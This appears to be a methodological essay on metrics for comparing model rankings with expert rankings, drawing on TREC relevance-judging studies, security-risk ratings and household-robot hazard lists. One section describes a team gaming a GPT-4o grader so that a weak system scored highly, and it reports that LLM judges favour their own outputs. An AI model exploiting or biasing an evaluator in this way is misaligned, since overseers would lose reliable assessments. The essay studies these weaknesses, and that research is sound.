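Ties made the CVSS result less certain. Of its 1,919 places, 1,678 went to flaws that all scored 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule, which put earlier publications first, determined most of the list. The most favorable tie-breaking would have raised the CVSS catch to 9, still well below 16. In the first quarter of 2026, however, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, and different tie-breaking could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5. Models that assign only a few coarse grades will have the same problem, so researchers should report the range of possible results as well as the result under their own rule.

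One can also fix the coverage and measure how far down the list a team must go to reach it. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would require fixing 58.1% of all flaws. It reports that the third version of EPSS reached similar coverage of exploited flaws, about 82%, with only 7.3% of all flaws. In the ten-hazard example, covering 60% of the severity takes one hazard from Model B's list, two from Model D's, three from Model A's and four from Model C's.

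### An uncertain budget

People choosing a model often don't know the budget, k. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends precision or recall at k when the budget is known, and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) when it varies. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen deserving item above a randomly chosen undeserving one. It counts every misordered pair equally, wherever the pair is in the list, so uncertainty about the budget is a reason to give the lower part of the list more weight than precision or recall at k does.

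With severities, one can average over the possible budgets directly. The item at position i gets attention only if the budget is at least i, so

expected severity covered = Σ severity(i) × P(k ≥ i)

This has the same form as the sum behind nDCG, with a probability in place of the discount. The usual logarithmic discount therefore amounts to an assumption about budgets. For ten items, it fits a team with a 37% chance of handling only one item, a 7% chance of handling exactly three and a 29% chance of handling all ten. Model C scores slightly higher than Model A on nDCG because it covers more when the budget is one item, and the discount implies that a one-item budget is much more likely than a budget of three, where Model C does badly.

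If every budget from one to ten is equally likely, Model B covers 143.9 units on average, Model D 131.6, Model A 126.1 and Model C 118.6, compared with 144.1 for the experts' order. A quicker way to find a model's total shortfall from the experts' order over all ten budgets is to add up the difference in severity between the two hazards in each of its discordant pairs. For Model A that is 70 + 90 + 20 = 180, or 18 units per budget.

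Suppose the severities also fall in equal steps. Differences in severity are then proportional to differences in rank, and the shortfall is proportional to Σd², the quantity in Spearman's rho. So rho ranks models correctly if every budget is equally likely and the severities are evenly spaced. Top-weighting is justified to the extent that small budgets are more likely than large ones or severity is concentrated in a few items.

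### The case for uniform measures

Some organisations use the whole list. According to Saeri and colleagues, the ISO 31000 standard advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, even the mildest risk gets some effort, so errors at the bottom of the list misdirect effort too.

But when a team spends in proportion to severity, errors at the top can misdirect more money than errors lower down. Suppose the team sets budget shares from the experts' severities and assigns them in the order of its model's list, so the first hazard gets 100/158 of the budget, the second gets 30/158, and so on. The team would send 57% of the money to the wrong hazards if it used Model A's list, and less than 1% if it used Model B's. If severities fell evenly from 10 to 1, it would misdirect about 4% with either list. The argument from spending therefore supports a uniform measure only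 when severities fall fairly evenly.

Another argument is that nobody knows how severe the risks are. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find few methods for putting probabilities on AI catastrophe scenarios or comparing their importance. The top risks may also be nearly equal in severity. Saeri's panel gave its two most severe risks, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, the same average of 3.49 out of 5. A top-weighted measure would penalise a model heavily for swapping them, although the swap is hardly a mistake.

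Even when the severities are unknown, it is better to try several plausible sets and see which conclusions hold than to assume that every error matters equally. With all ten budgets equally likely, Model C has the largest shortfall under the steep severities and ties with Model D for the largest under the even ones. The order of Models A and D is less certain, because Model D does better than Model A under the steep severities and worse under the even ones.

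Uniform measures also make more sense when researchers are comparing models without a particular use in mind. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that correcting the order of two neighbouring items raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) more when they are nearer the top. They argue that without a specific use, there is no reason to value one correction over another.

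The lower ranks are also useful for diagnosing a model. A score at k = 3 rests on three choices, and a single slip can ruin it, while tau uses all 45 pairs. The 2026 result in *Ties at the Top* was 4 against 3, which is very little evidence about which ranking is better. A model that orders the milder hazards badly may also do badly on the next list, where hazards of the same kind could be at the top. This seems to me

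 a good reason to report a uniform score alongside the top-weighted one, but not to choose a triage tool by the uniform score alone.

The hardest objection to answer concerns the choice of weights. A researcher can try many discounts, cut-offs and values of p, then report the one that makes a favoured model look best. In the ten-hazard example, changing k alone can put any of the four models last. Researchers may also adopt a measure out of habit. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better than AUROC when positive cases are rare. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) argues that weighted safety metrics need evidence for their weights.

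However, equal weights also need a justification. Data can sometimes supply the weights. Kumar and Vassilvitskii based one set of weights on how often people clicked each search result, which was 48.8% for the first, 14.6% for the second and 2.7% for the tenth. A risk team could use records of how far down its past lists it got. As with p in rank-biased overlap, the team should fix the weights before seeing any model's results.

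Weighting can also make the choice of formula matter less. Kumar and Vassilvitskii compared Kendall's distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, with the footrule distance, which adds up how far each item has moved. On about 80,000 search queries, the correlation between the two distances was 0.960 without weights and 0.974 to 0.978 with them.

### Misses and false alarms

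When the budget is fixed and the experts mark exactly k items, every miss comes with a false alarm, because a hazard that wrongly drops out leaves a place for another. The two can differ in number when a model decides for itself how many items to flag. A chatbot that declines dangerous requests has no quota, for example. Flores and colleagues give a false alarm a cost of c and a miss a cost of 1 − c, with c between 0 and 1:

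total cost = c × false alarms + (1 − c) × misses

At c = 0.5, a miss and a false alarm count equally, so minimising their weighted total is the same as maximising accuracy, the share of items classified correctly. At c = 0.02, one miss counts as much as 49 false alarms. Accuracy was still the most common measure at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences that Flores and colleagues surveyed.

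A medical example from Flores and colleagues shows how much the harm from each kind of error can matter. Doctors may offer tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold, and the suggested thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues tuned one model to a threshold of 2% and compared it with three others on log loss, where lower is better. The tuned model was the worst over all possible thresholds, at 0.193 against about 0.156, but the best over the range doctors consider, at 0.0123 against 0.0153.

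A similar split appears in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026). GPT-4o mini scored below the best models on macro-F1, which averages performance across the categories without weighting errors by severity. But it had the lowest rate of under-triage, which means rating a patient's message as less urgent than its reference label.

McDermott and colleagues also object to top-weighting when a miss does serious harm. In cancer screening, doctors set a low threshold to miss few cases, and the errors that then matter are cancers far down the model's list. A measure that concentrates on the top of that list gives those errors little weight. The objection applies to tau-AP, which penalises Model D's false alarm more than Model C's miss, but not to weights based on the experts' ranks.

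If false alarms take little time or money to handle, a team can also protect itself by looking further down the list. With Model C, dealing with four hazards instead of three raises the severity covered from 45 units to 145.

### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking shows that one hazard is worse than another but not by how much. Risk matrices, the grids that combine a grade for likelihood with a grade for severity, lose the same information. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When the most likely hazards are the least severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

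Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives an example with two biological agents, each scored from 1 to 6 on three properties. The first scores 3, 3 and 6, and the second scores 4, 4 and 4. If 3 and 4 count as medium and 5 and 6 as high, the first agent looks worse because it has one high grade and the second has none. But if the risk is the product of the scores, the second agent is worse, at 64 against 54. (Rozell prints 36 instead of 54, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Rozell also warns that top grades with no upper limit, such as "over 20%", hide the differences between the largest risks.

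Better scales can recover some of this information. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a matrix whose cells grow as the risk rises, to reflect exponential increases. People using it answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register used the same shape.

Measures of agreement can also account for magnitudes. Kumar and Vassilvitskii give each item its own weight and penalize each discordant pair by the product of its two weights. With the severities as weights, the total penalty is 5 for Model B, 700 for Model D, 4,300 for Model A and 4,500 for Model C. Vigna's objection to multiplying applies here too, since the penalty is 300 for swapping hazards 2 and 3 but only 100 for ranking hazard 10 above hazard 1. Bhamidipati and Pal (2009), in *Comparing Scores Intended for Ranking*, propose a version of Kendall's distance that uses the spacing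 between scores as well as their order. Penalizing each discordant pair by its difference in severity follows the same idea, and gives those two errors penalties of 20 and 99.

Two risks can have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe. Saeri's panel gave dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the same average severity, but gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years and competitive dynamics 16.6%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real, but an organisation concerned mainly with catastrophes would want to know about it.

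The benefit of acting on an error can also differ from its severity. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ranking 720 chatbot answers, half of them wrong, for a reviewer who could check 144. The first ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The second also considered how easily a reviewer could correct each error and how much harm it would do. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unchecked, the lowest share possible. The second caught about 102 errors that the reviewer could correct with the available evidence, compared with 43 for the first. But it left more error unchecked when errors were weighted by severity, because some of the most serious ones were hard to fix. Which ranking is better therefore depends on whether reviewers can just block a bad answer or have to repair it.

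Cox (2009) goes further in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, arguing that working down any list can waste money when the benefits of different actions are correlated. Organisations should instead choose the set of actions that works best together. Suppose that dealing with hazard 1 also removes hazard 2. A team that works down the experts' list and deals with hazards 1, 2 and 3 removes 140 units of harm, but it would remove 145 by dealing with hazards 1, 3 and 4. A model that ranked those three first would score lower on every measure for departing from the experts' order, even though acting on its list would remove more harm.

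## Does changing the measure change the verdict on a model?

The most direct tests of this question come from search engine evaluation. At TREC, research groups run their search systems on the same queries. Assessors from NIST, the US standards institute that organises TREC, then grade how relevant the returned passages are, usually from 0 to 3. A formula such as nDCG turns the grades into a score for each system, which determines its rank. Grading by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. That produces two rankings of the same systems, one from human grades and one from the model's.

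These rankings order search systems, not hazards, and first place is a good result rather than a bad one. The measures still behave the same way for hazards, because tau or RBO gives the same score whatever the items are. The typical level of agreement is less likely to carry over. A system's score averages grades over dozens of queries, so many of a model's mistakes cancel out, while a model that ranks hazards may rate each one only once. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) found a tau of 0.890 between the human and automatic rankings when they averaged scores over 27 queries before ranking the systems. When they ranked the systems separately for each query, tau averaged only 0.553.

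### GPT-4 and five years of search systems

In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) used GPT-4's grades for five years of a TREC track on passage search, with 35 to 100 systems a year. They scored the systems by average precision (AP), which treats a passage as either relevant or not, and by nDCG, which uses the full range of grades. They compared the human and GPT-4 rankings by tau and by two top-weighted measures, tau-AP and RBO. They set RBO's p to 0.7, which puts about two-thirds of the weight on the first three depths.

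| Systems scored by | Measure | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Tau | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| AP | Tau-AP | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| AP | RBO | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| nDCG | Tau | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| nDCG | Tau-AP | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| nDCG | RBO | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Tau and RBO differ most in 2019 with AP. The tau of 0.62 suggests that GPT-4's grades are moderately useful. But the RBO is 0.11, and a random ordering of that year's 36 systems would average 0.09, so by RBO the grades are almost useless for finding the best systems.

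RBO and tau have different scales, so in most of the table a lower RBO proves little by itself. Cases where the two measures put a pair of years in opposite order are better evidence. With nDCG, tau is higher for 2020 than for 2019 (0.90 against 0.80), but RBO is much higher for 2019 (0.93 against 0.54). Of the five years, 2020 has the highest tau and the lowest RBO. The measures disagree on the order of seven of the ten pairs of years, and the small differences in what a random list would score can't explain that.

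The reversal could still depend on very few systems. If one system out of 59 dropped from first place to fourth and the rest stayed in order, RBO would fall to 0.546, about its value for 2020, and tau would fall by less than 0.004. Model C makes the same mistake in the ten-hazard example. Whether it matters depends on how much better the first system was than the next three, which neither measure takes into account.

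Tau-AP is easier to compare with tau because the two share a scale. It is lower than tau in all ten cases, by an average of 0.12 with AP and 0.04 with nDCG, though the cases aren't independent because each year's systems appear twice. The lower values look like evidence that GPT-4 makes more of its errors near the top, but there is another possible explanation, discussed below with the results for the top 20 systems.

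A high correlation can also hide large errors about individual systems. In 2020, only 10 of the 59 systems kept the same place when Otero and colleagues scored them by AP, and 13 did when they used nDCG. Across the five years, some systems moved more than 40 places. GPT-4's grades also produced too many significant differences between systems. Among pairs with no statistically significant difference under human grades, GPT-4's grades produced one in 36% to 72% of cases, depending on the year and the scoring formula, even with equal numbers of queries on both sides.

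The design has a serious weakness, however, because the two rankings come from different queries. GPT-4 graded only the queries that people had not. In 2019, people graded 43 queries and GPT-4 graded 157. A system that happens to do well on the 43 may do worse on the 157, so the rankings would differ somewhat even if two groups of people had graded the two sets.

Studies that use the same queries for both rankings find much closer agreement. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared human grades with GPT-4o's for the same five years. It scored the systems by a version of AP and found a tau of 0.946 for 2019 and between 0.849 and 0.930 for the other years. Otero and colleagues found 0.62 for 2019. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4, which may explain part of the gap, but the different queries probably explain much of it.

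The reversal between 2019 and 2020 still appears on shared queries. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade the passages that people had graded. When systems were scored by nDCG on their first ten results, tau was higher for 2020 (0.938 against 0.892) and RBO was higher for 2019 (0.887 against 0.792). The two RBO values are much closer than in Otero's table, so the measures still disagree, but much less.

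### Choosing between models

Comparing years shows which data set a model handled better, but people choosing a model want to know which of two models is better on the same data. Mohtadi and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights, using different scoring formulas and amounts of text. In ten of these comparisons, tau and RBO gave the same result eight times, with GPT-4o ahead each time.

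In both exceptions, the two models had nearly equal tau. On the 2019 data, with AP as the scoring formula and short summaries as input, Llama had the higher tau (0.940 against 0.934) and GPT-4o had the higher RBO (0.850 against 0.801). In the other case, tau differed by only 0.002. So the measure rarely changes the verdict when one model is clearly better, but it can when two are nearly level. Developers often face such close comparisons when they compare strong models or two versions of the same model.

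The measure can also change which way of using a model looks best. Mohtadi and colleagues gave GPT-4o either full passages or summaries of about 80 or 120 tokens (short pieces of text). The results below are for the 2019 data, measured with nDCG.

| What GPT-4o read | Tau | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| 80-token summary | 0.922 | 0.845 |
| 120-token summary | 0.910 | 0.771 |
| Full passage | 0.892 | 0.887 |

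Full passages are the worst of the three options by tau but the best by RBO. They would therefore suit someone who wanted to know which few systems were strongest. The short summaries, which are also cheaper, would be the better choice for ranking all the systems. But the differences in tau are small, and full passages came last on both measures when AP was used instead of nDCG.

### The top 20 systems

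Upadhyay and colleagues make the strongest case that a model's grades can replace human ones. They studied 77 sets of results from 19 teams at TREC 2024, using UMBRELA, a tool that prompts GPT-4o to grade passages. The organisers had collected the queries only weeks before the deadline, so GPT-4o could not have learned the human grades in training. Tau was 0.890 with nDCG on the first 20 results, and 0.944 with nDCG on the first 100. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA's grades can replace fully manual ones for measuring how well systems perform overall, and found no clear benefit from having people filter or edit the automatic grades.

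That level of agreement is about what one might expect from a second group of people. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, cite an earlier comparison in which two independent sets of human grades produced rankings of the systems at one TREC that agreed with a tau of 0.896. They suggest 0.9 as a minimum for accepting automatic grades.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the TREC 2024 data and reached the opposite conclusion. Tau was 0.89 across the 75 systems they analysed but only 0.51 among the 20 that did best under human grades. The system ranked first under UMBRELA's grades came fifth under human grades, and the system ranked first under human grades came sixth under UMBRELA's. Clarke and Dietz argue that agreement at the top is what counts, because researchers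 usually publish a new system to show that it beats the best existing ones.

Their figures are correct, but a fall in tau is hard to interpret when only the top of the list is kept. Systems in the top 20 are usually closer in quality than systems in the whole list, so they are easier to put in the wrong order. The full list also contains many easy pairs, such as the best system and the worst, which raise tau. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, had already warned against relying on fixed thresholds for tau for similar reasons. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, point out that adding more varied systems can inflate the correlation even if a model can't separate the best ones.

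A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model ranks 75 systems correctly except that it reverses each consecutive group of five, giving 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, then 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, and so on. It makes the same mistakes throughout the list. Each group contains 10 discordant pairs, so 150 of the 2,775 pairs in the full list are discordant, compared with 40 of the 190 pairs in the top 20.

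| Systems included | Tau found by Clarke and Dietz | Tau in the invented list |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

The invented list has no extra errors at the top, yet it reproduces most of the drop from 0.89 to 0.51. The drop therefore doesn't show that UMBRELA is worse at judging good systems than poor ones.

The same example helps interpret Otero's tau-AP results. The invented list has a tau-AP of 0.75, well below its tau of 0.89. Tau-AP equals tau on average only if, at every position, the same share of the systems ranked above that position belong below it. When the errors are swaps between near neighbours, that share is larger near the top because fewer systems are ranked above. A gap between tau and tau-AP therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes more swaps at the top than elsewhere.

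Whatever the cause, Clarke and Dietz are still right that a tau of 0.89 over 75 systems does not mean that the order of the best 20 is reliable. Someone who needs to know which system is best should take the 0.51 seriously. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they had no second set of human grades for the same queries, so we can't tell whether another group of assessors would have done any better among the top 20.

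People graded only 27 queries in full, which also adds noise. Clarke and Dietz accept that chance may explain some of the differences at the top. When Upadhyay and colleagues repeated their analysis on random sets of 18 of those queries, tau averaged 0.811, and with 9 queries it averaged 0.768. More queries might well raise agreement on the ranking of the leading systems too.

Tau also does not always fall when researchers keep only the stronger systems. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents an automatic way of grading reports written by AI systems, compared results for all 59 entries with those for the 12 that their teams had marked as highest priority. Tau rose by 0.01 for its own method and fell by 0.1 for a rival method, GINGER. But because the teams set these priorities themselves, the 12 entries may differ more in quality than a true top 12 would.

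Newer models seem to do better at the very top. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, combined grades from several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with human grades on 22 long queries. Judging by the published scores, both human and model grades appear to put the same two systems first and the same ten in the top ten. Tau within the top ten is only about 0.51, but RBO at p = 0.7 is about 0.88 because most of the differences in order come after the first two places.

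Many of those differences hardly matter. Of the 11 discordant pairs in the top ten, six involve systems that people ranked sixth to ninth, and the human scores for those systems all lie within 0.0024 of each other. Tau still counts each of these pairs as a full error. A low tau among the worst hazards could be just as harmless if experts rate those hazards almost equally, as Saeri's panel did with its top two, but it would be a serious failure if severity falls steeply down the ranking.

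### When systems use the grader's own labels

Clarke's team entered a system in TREC 2024 that they had built to exploit automatic grading. They collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs to put them in order. The system came fifth under UMBRELA's grades but 28th under human grades, which in the terms used for hazards is a false alarm. If the other systems had all stayed in the same order, an error of this size would have lowered tau by less than 0.02, so tau can be high even when someone has gamed the grader.

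Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They re-ordered each system's results by UMBRELA's labels and compared the human and automatic rankings again. Tau among the top 60 fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. It was 0.44 among the top 20, 0.38 among the top ten and −0.40 among the top five. The last figure is weak evidence by itself because it is based on only ten pairs of systems, seven of which the two rankings put in opposite orders.

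The scores themselves are more worrying. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, almost perfect, under UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human grades. The re-ordering did improve the systems' scores under human grades, so UMBRELA's labels contain useful information about relevance, but they can't serve as an independent check on systems that have already used them.

The simulation is an extreme case, since real teams wouldn't all have the organisers' exact labels. But milder versions of the problem seem common. Balog and colleagues found that models used as judges favoured search systems built on language models. Meng and colleagues turned eight search models into judges and found that each tended to rate its own results highest, followed by those of models from the same family.

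A similar problem could arise with risk if a developer uses a model to remove dangerous answers from a chatbot and then uses the same model to rank the remaining answers. The model is likely to miss the same dangers both times. Switching between tau and a top-weighted measure would not fix that, and the developer would need grades from another source.

### Good rankings from poor grades

The measures compared so far all concern the ranking of systems. Researchers can also measure how often a model gives a passage the same grade as a person does, and this often changes which model looks best.

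*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) reports on the LLMJudge challenge, in which eight teams, including the organisers' own, used language models to produce 42 sets of grades for the same 4,423 query-passage pairs. Tau between the human and automatic rankings of systems was high for every set, from 0.83 to 0.95. Cohen's kappa, unweighted here so that only exact matches count, was low for every set, from 0.06 to 0.29. Five of the 42 sets show how little tau and kappa predict each other.

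| Set of grades | Tau | Kappa | Passages given the top grade (people gave 377) |
|---|---|---|---|
| prophet-setting2 | 0.952 | 0.176 | 17 |
| TREMA-4prompts | 0.948 | 0.183 | 432 |
| NISTRetrieval-instruct0 | 0.944 | 0.188 | 0 |
| willia-umbrela1 | 0.901 | 0.286 | 249 |
| TREMA-nuggets | 0.866 | 0.060 | 359 |

The set with the best tau, prophet-setting2, comes 28th out of 42 on kappa. The set with the best kappa, willia-umbrela1, ties for 25th on tau. A team would therefore choose quite a different grader depending on whether it looked at rankings or grades.

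Poor grades can produce a good ranking because a consistent error affects all the systems in much the same way. If a model gives a 2 wherever people give a 3, every system loses some credit and the order may hardly change. Random errors also tend to cancel over many passages. UMBRELA's results at TREC 2024 follow the same pattern. In the data that produced the tau of 0.890, UMBRELA and the human assessors agreed on the top grade for 263 passages, but UMBRELA gave the top grade to another 384 that people had graded one step lower.

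Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, gave several models the same prompt and found that, on the 2023 data, which of two models did better depended on the measure. Llama-3.3-70B had a higher tau than GPT-4o (0.946 against 0.911) but a lower kappa (0.233 against 0.308). On the 2020 data, GPT-4o was ahead on both. FLAN-T5-large, a far smaller model, had a kappa of only 0.062 on the 2023 data, about 80% below GPT-4o's, but its tau was 0.868, less than 5% below. Farzi and Dietz recommend large models when the individual grades matter and accept that smaller ones may be good enough for ranking systems.

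The formula that turns grades into scores can matter as much as the measure of agreement. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, concludes that model grades may be good enough to compare systems by nDCG or by the position of the first relevant result, but are inadequate for comparing them by precision or recall on the first ten results, two scores that ignore the order within the ten. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes the same split in its review of earlier work. In Otero's 2019 results, changing the formula from AP to nDCG raised tau from 0.62 to 0.80 and RBO from 0.11 to 0.93, a bigger change than most of the gaps between tau and tau-AP.

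People often use risk grades directly, so errors in individual grades don't average out. A security team might send every flaw that a model rates Critical to a human reviewer. If the model graded flaws the way NISTRetrieval-instruct0 graded passages, the reviewer would receive nothing, even though that set of grades had a tau of 0.944. The team could find this out in a few minutes by counting how many of the flaws that experts rate Critical the model also rates Critical.

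## What do comparisons of ranked hazards show?

Studies that rank hazards are smaller than the search-engine studies and rarely report a top-weighted score. One of them publishes its average ratings in full, so readers can calculate the missing scores. In that study, the model with the lowest tau is also the best choice for a security team that can deal with only two or three problems.

### Eighteen security questions

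*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* compares how 50 people and five models assessed the security of a company's business partner. Both groups read the partner's answers to 18 questions, one for each topic in the CIS Controls (a standard list of security practices), and rated the risk on each from 0 to 10. Of the 50 people, 32 were senior or specialist professionals, but only 21 of the 50 worked in information security. Each model rated every question five times, and the results were averaged.

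The study measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which compares the ratings themselves instead of the ranks and also runs from −1 to 1. The average of the five models' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings of all 50 people, 0.82 with those of the senior group, and 0.60 with those of the 18 less senior people.

The table below uses the senior group as the reference ranking because its averages contain no ties. The Pearson figures come from the study, and the other columns are new calculations from its published averages. Neither version of tau is adjusted for ties. The experts' second-ranked topic was vulnerability management, meaning how the partner finds and fixes known flaws.

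| Model | Pearson | Tau | Weighted tau, experts' ranks | Where it ranks vulnerability management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 0.853 | 0.451 | 0.700 | 2nd |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.847 | 0.516 | 0.680 | 5th |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.775 | 0.667 | 0.755 | Tied for 5th with three others |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.638 | 4th |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.639 | 0.477 | 0.613 | Tied for 5th with one other |

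ChatGPT comes first on Pearson's correlation and last on tau. Its five riskiest topics are the same as the experts', with only the third and fourth swapped. Its order for the other 13 topics is almost unrelated to theirs. Tau among those 13 is −0.05 for ChatGPT and 0.46 for Llama, and pairs among these topics make up 78 of the 153 pairs in the full list.

Many of those 78 pairs may not matter, because the experts' average ratings for the 13 topics range only from 2.8 to 4.0 and many differ only slightly. Pearson's correlation gives little weight to such small differences and much more to topics rated far from the average. For example, the experts rated the partner's incomplete software inventory 6.2, against an average of 3.9 across all topics. Pearson's correlation therefore behaves somewhat like a top-weighted measure on a list with a few high ratings.

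All five models also score higher on weighted tau than on tau, but in the search-engine results tau-AP was always below tau. A uniform measure makes every model here look worse than it is at the top of the list, so we can't assume that such a measure will make a model look better.

Suppose a team can deal with only two topics. ChatGPT's top two topics match the experts'. The other four models all replace vulnerability management with either staff training or the management of outside suppliers. If the experts' ratings can be added up, those four models' choices cover 7% to 9% less risk than ChatGPT's. With three topics, ChatGPT's lead is slightly smaller. The differences are modest because the experts' ratings don't fall very steeply from one topic to the next.

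The team would still choose Llama if it used weighted tau. Llama misplaces vulnerability management, but this affects only a few pairs, and its better order further down the ranking makes up for the error. A top-weighted measure can therefore favour the wrong model for a small budget if its weights fall too slowly.

The result also depends on whose ratings serve as the reference. When compared with the ratings of the 18 less senior people, ChatGPT falls from first to third on Pearson's correlation. That group ranked the hardware inventory second, while the senior group ranked it ninth and ChatGPT ranked it last.

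### When the order is right but the ratings are too low

In the same study, the average rating was 1.94 for the models and 3.60 for all 50 people. The models' combined average was lower on every question, but a few ratings from individual models matched or exceeded the human average. For example, Gemini rated the software inventory 5.8, compared with an average of 5.5 for all the people.

Tau, rho and the top-weighted measures can't detect a uniform underestimate. If a model halved all its ratings, its nDCG would stay the same, because nDCG uses the experts' severities but only the order of the model's ratings. Pearson's correlation wouldn't change either, because it doesn't depend on the average level of the ratings or how widely they spread.

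The underestimate matters if an organisation acts on every risk above a fixed level. If it investigated every topic rated 3 or more, the average human ratings would lead it to investigate 17 of the 18 topics. ChatGPT's ratings would lead it to investigate five, Gemini's three, and those of any of the other three models two. The simplest safeguard is to report the average difference in ratings alongside any measure of rank agreement.

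In practice, the gap was only 0.3 points for staff training but 2.5 for the hardware inventory, and uneven gaps like these change the order of the risks. The study's explanation is that the experts gave more weight to incomplete inventories than the models did.

A lower rating is not necessarily a mistake either. Most of the partner's answers described fairly good security. For instance, it said it ran anti-malware software on every device, tested it quarterly and managed it centrally. People still gave this answer an average rating of 3.5, while no model rated it above 2.3. The study did not track later breaches, which could have shown whose ratings were more accurate.

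Models also gave lower figures than experts in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made the same estimates while playing five invented experts with different backgrounds. The calculation multiplies four factors:

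expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, sometimes by 70%. These errors multiply, so if a model were 70% too low on all three quantities and exactly right on the chance of success, its total would be 37 times too small. Murray and colleagues found that the experts expected a much larger rise in total risk than the model did, with a difference of more than tenfold in some cases.

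An underestimate that affects some factors but not others can also change a ranking. Suppose AI makes one kind of attack more likely to succeed and another kind more frequent. A model that underestimates only frequency would rank the second kind too low. Murray and colleagues used the model's estimates to compare nine attack scenarios, but the panel of experts had estimated only one of them. For the other eight, a single expert checked the model's figures for implausible values. We therefore don't know whether a panel would have ranked the nine scenarios the same way.

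Some of the model's results look wrong. In two scenarios, its figures implied that access to current AI would reduce the harm attackers do. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to its prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. In other cases, it predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less than a weaker one, although the more capable AI was described in the prompt as able to do everything the weaker one could. The experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with the AI's ability.

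### Household hazards

*CAPSafe* ranks 41 hazards that a household robot might cause, from leaving a fridge open to covering a lit candle with a cloth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 separately scored each hazard's severity, and Spearman's rho between their scores was 0.94. The two models' scores agree very closely, but the models may well share the same mistakes.

The only check against people was the one described earlier, in which three of the researchers' colleagues judged each pair of hazards by majority vote and agreed with the models' order on 28 of 30 pairs (93.3%). Half of the pairs included a hazard from the top level, "severe". In ten of those 15, the other hazard was only moderate or low, which should make the choice easy. The other five paired a severe hazard with a high one.

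Those five pairs are too few to show much. If the true rate of agreement between people and the models were only 60%, they would still agree on all five pairs about 8% of the time.

The order within the top level matters because that level contains 17 of the 41 hazards. Those 17 form 136 pairs, and nobody checked any of these pairs. The human check therefore wouldn't help someone with time to prevent only three hazards decide which three to choose. Some of the 136 comparisons are trivial, though, since six of the 17 severe hazards are versions of putting metal in a microwave or switching it on with metal inside.

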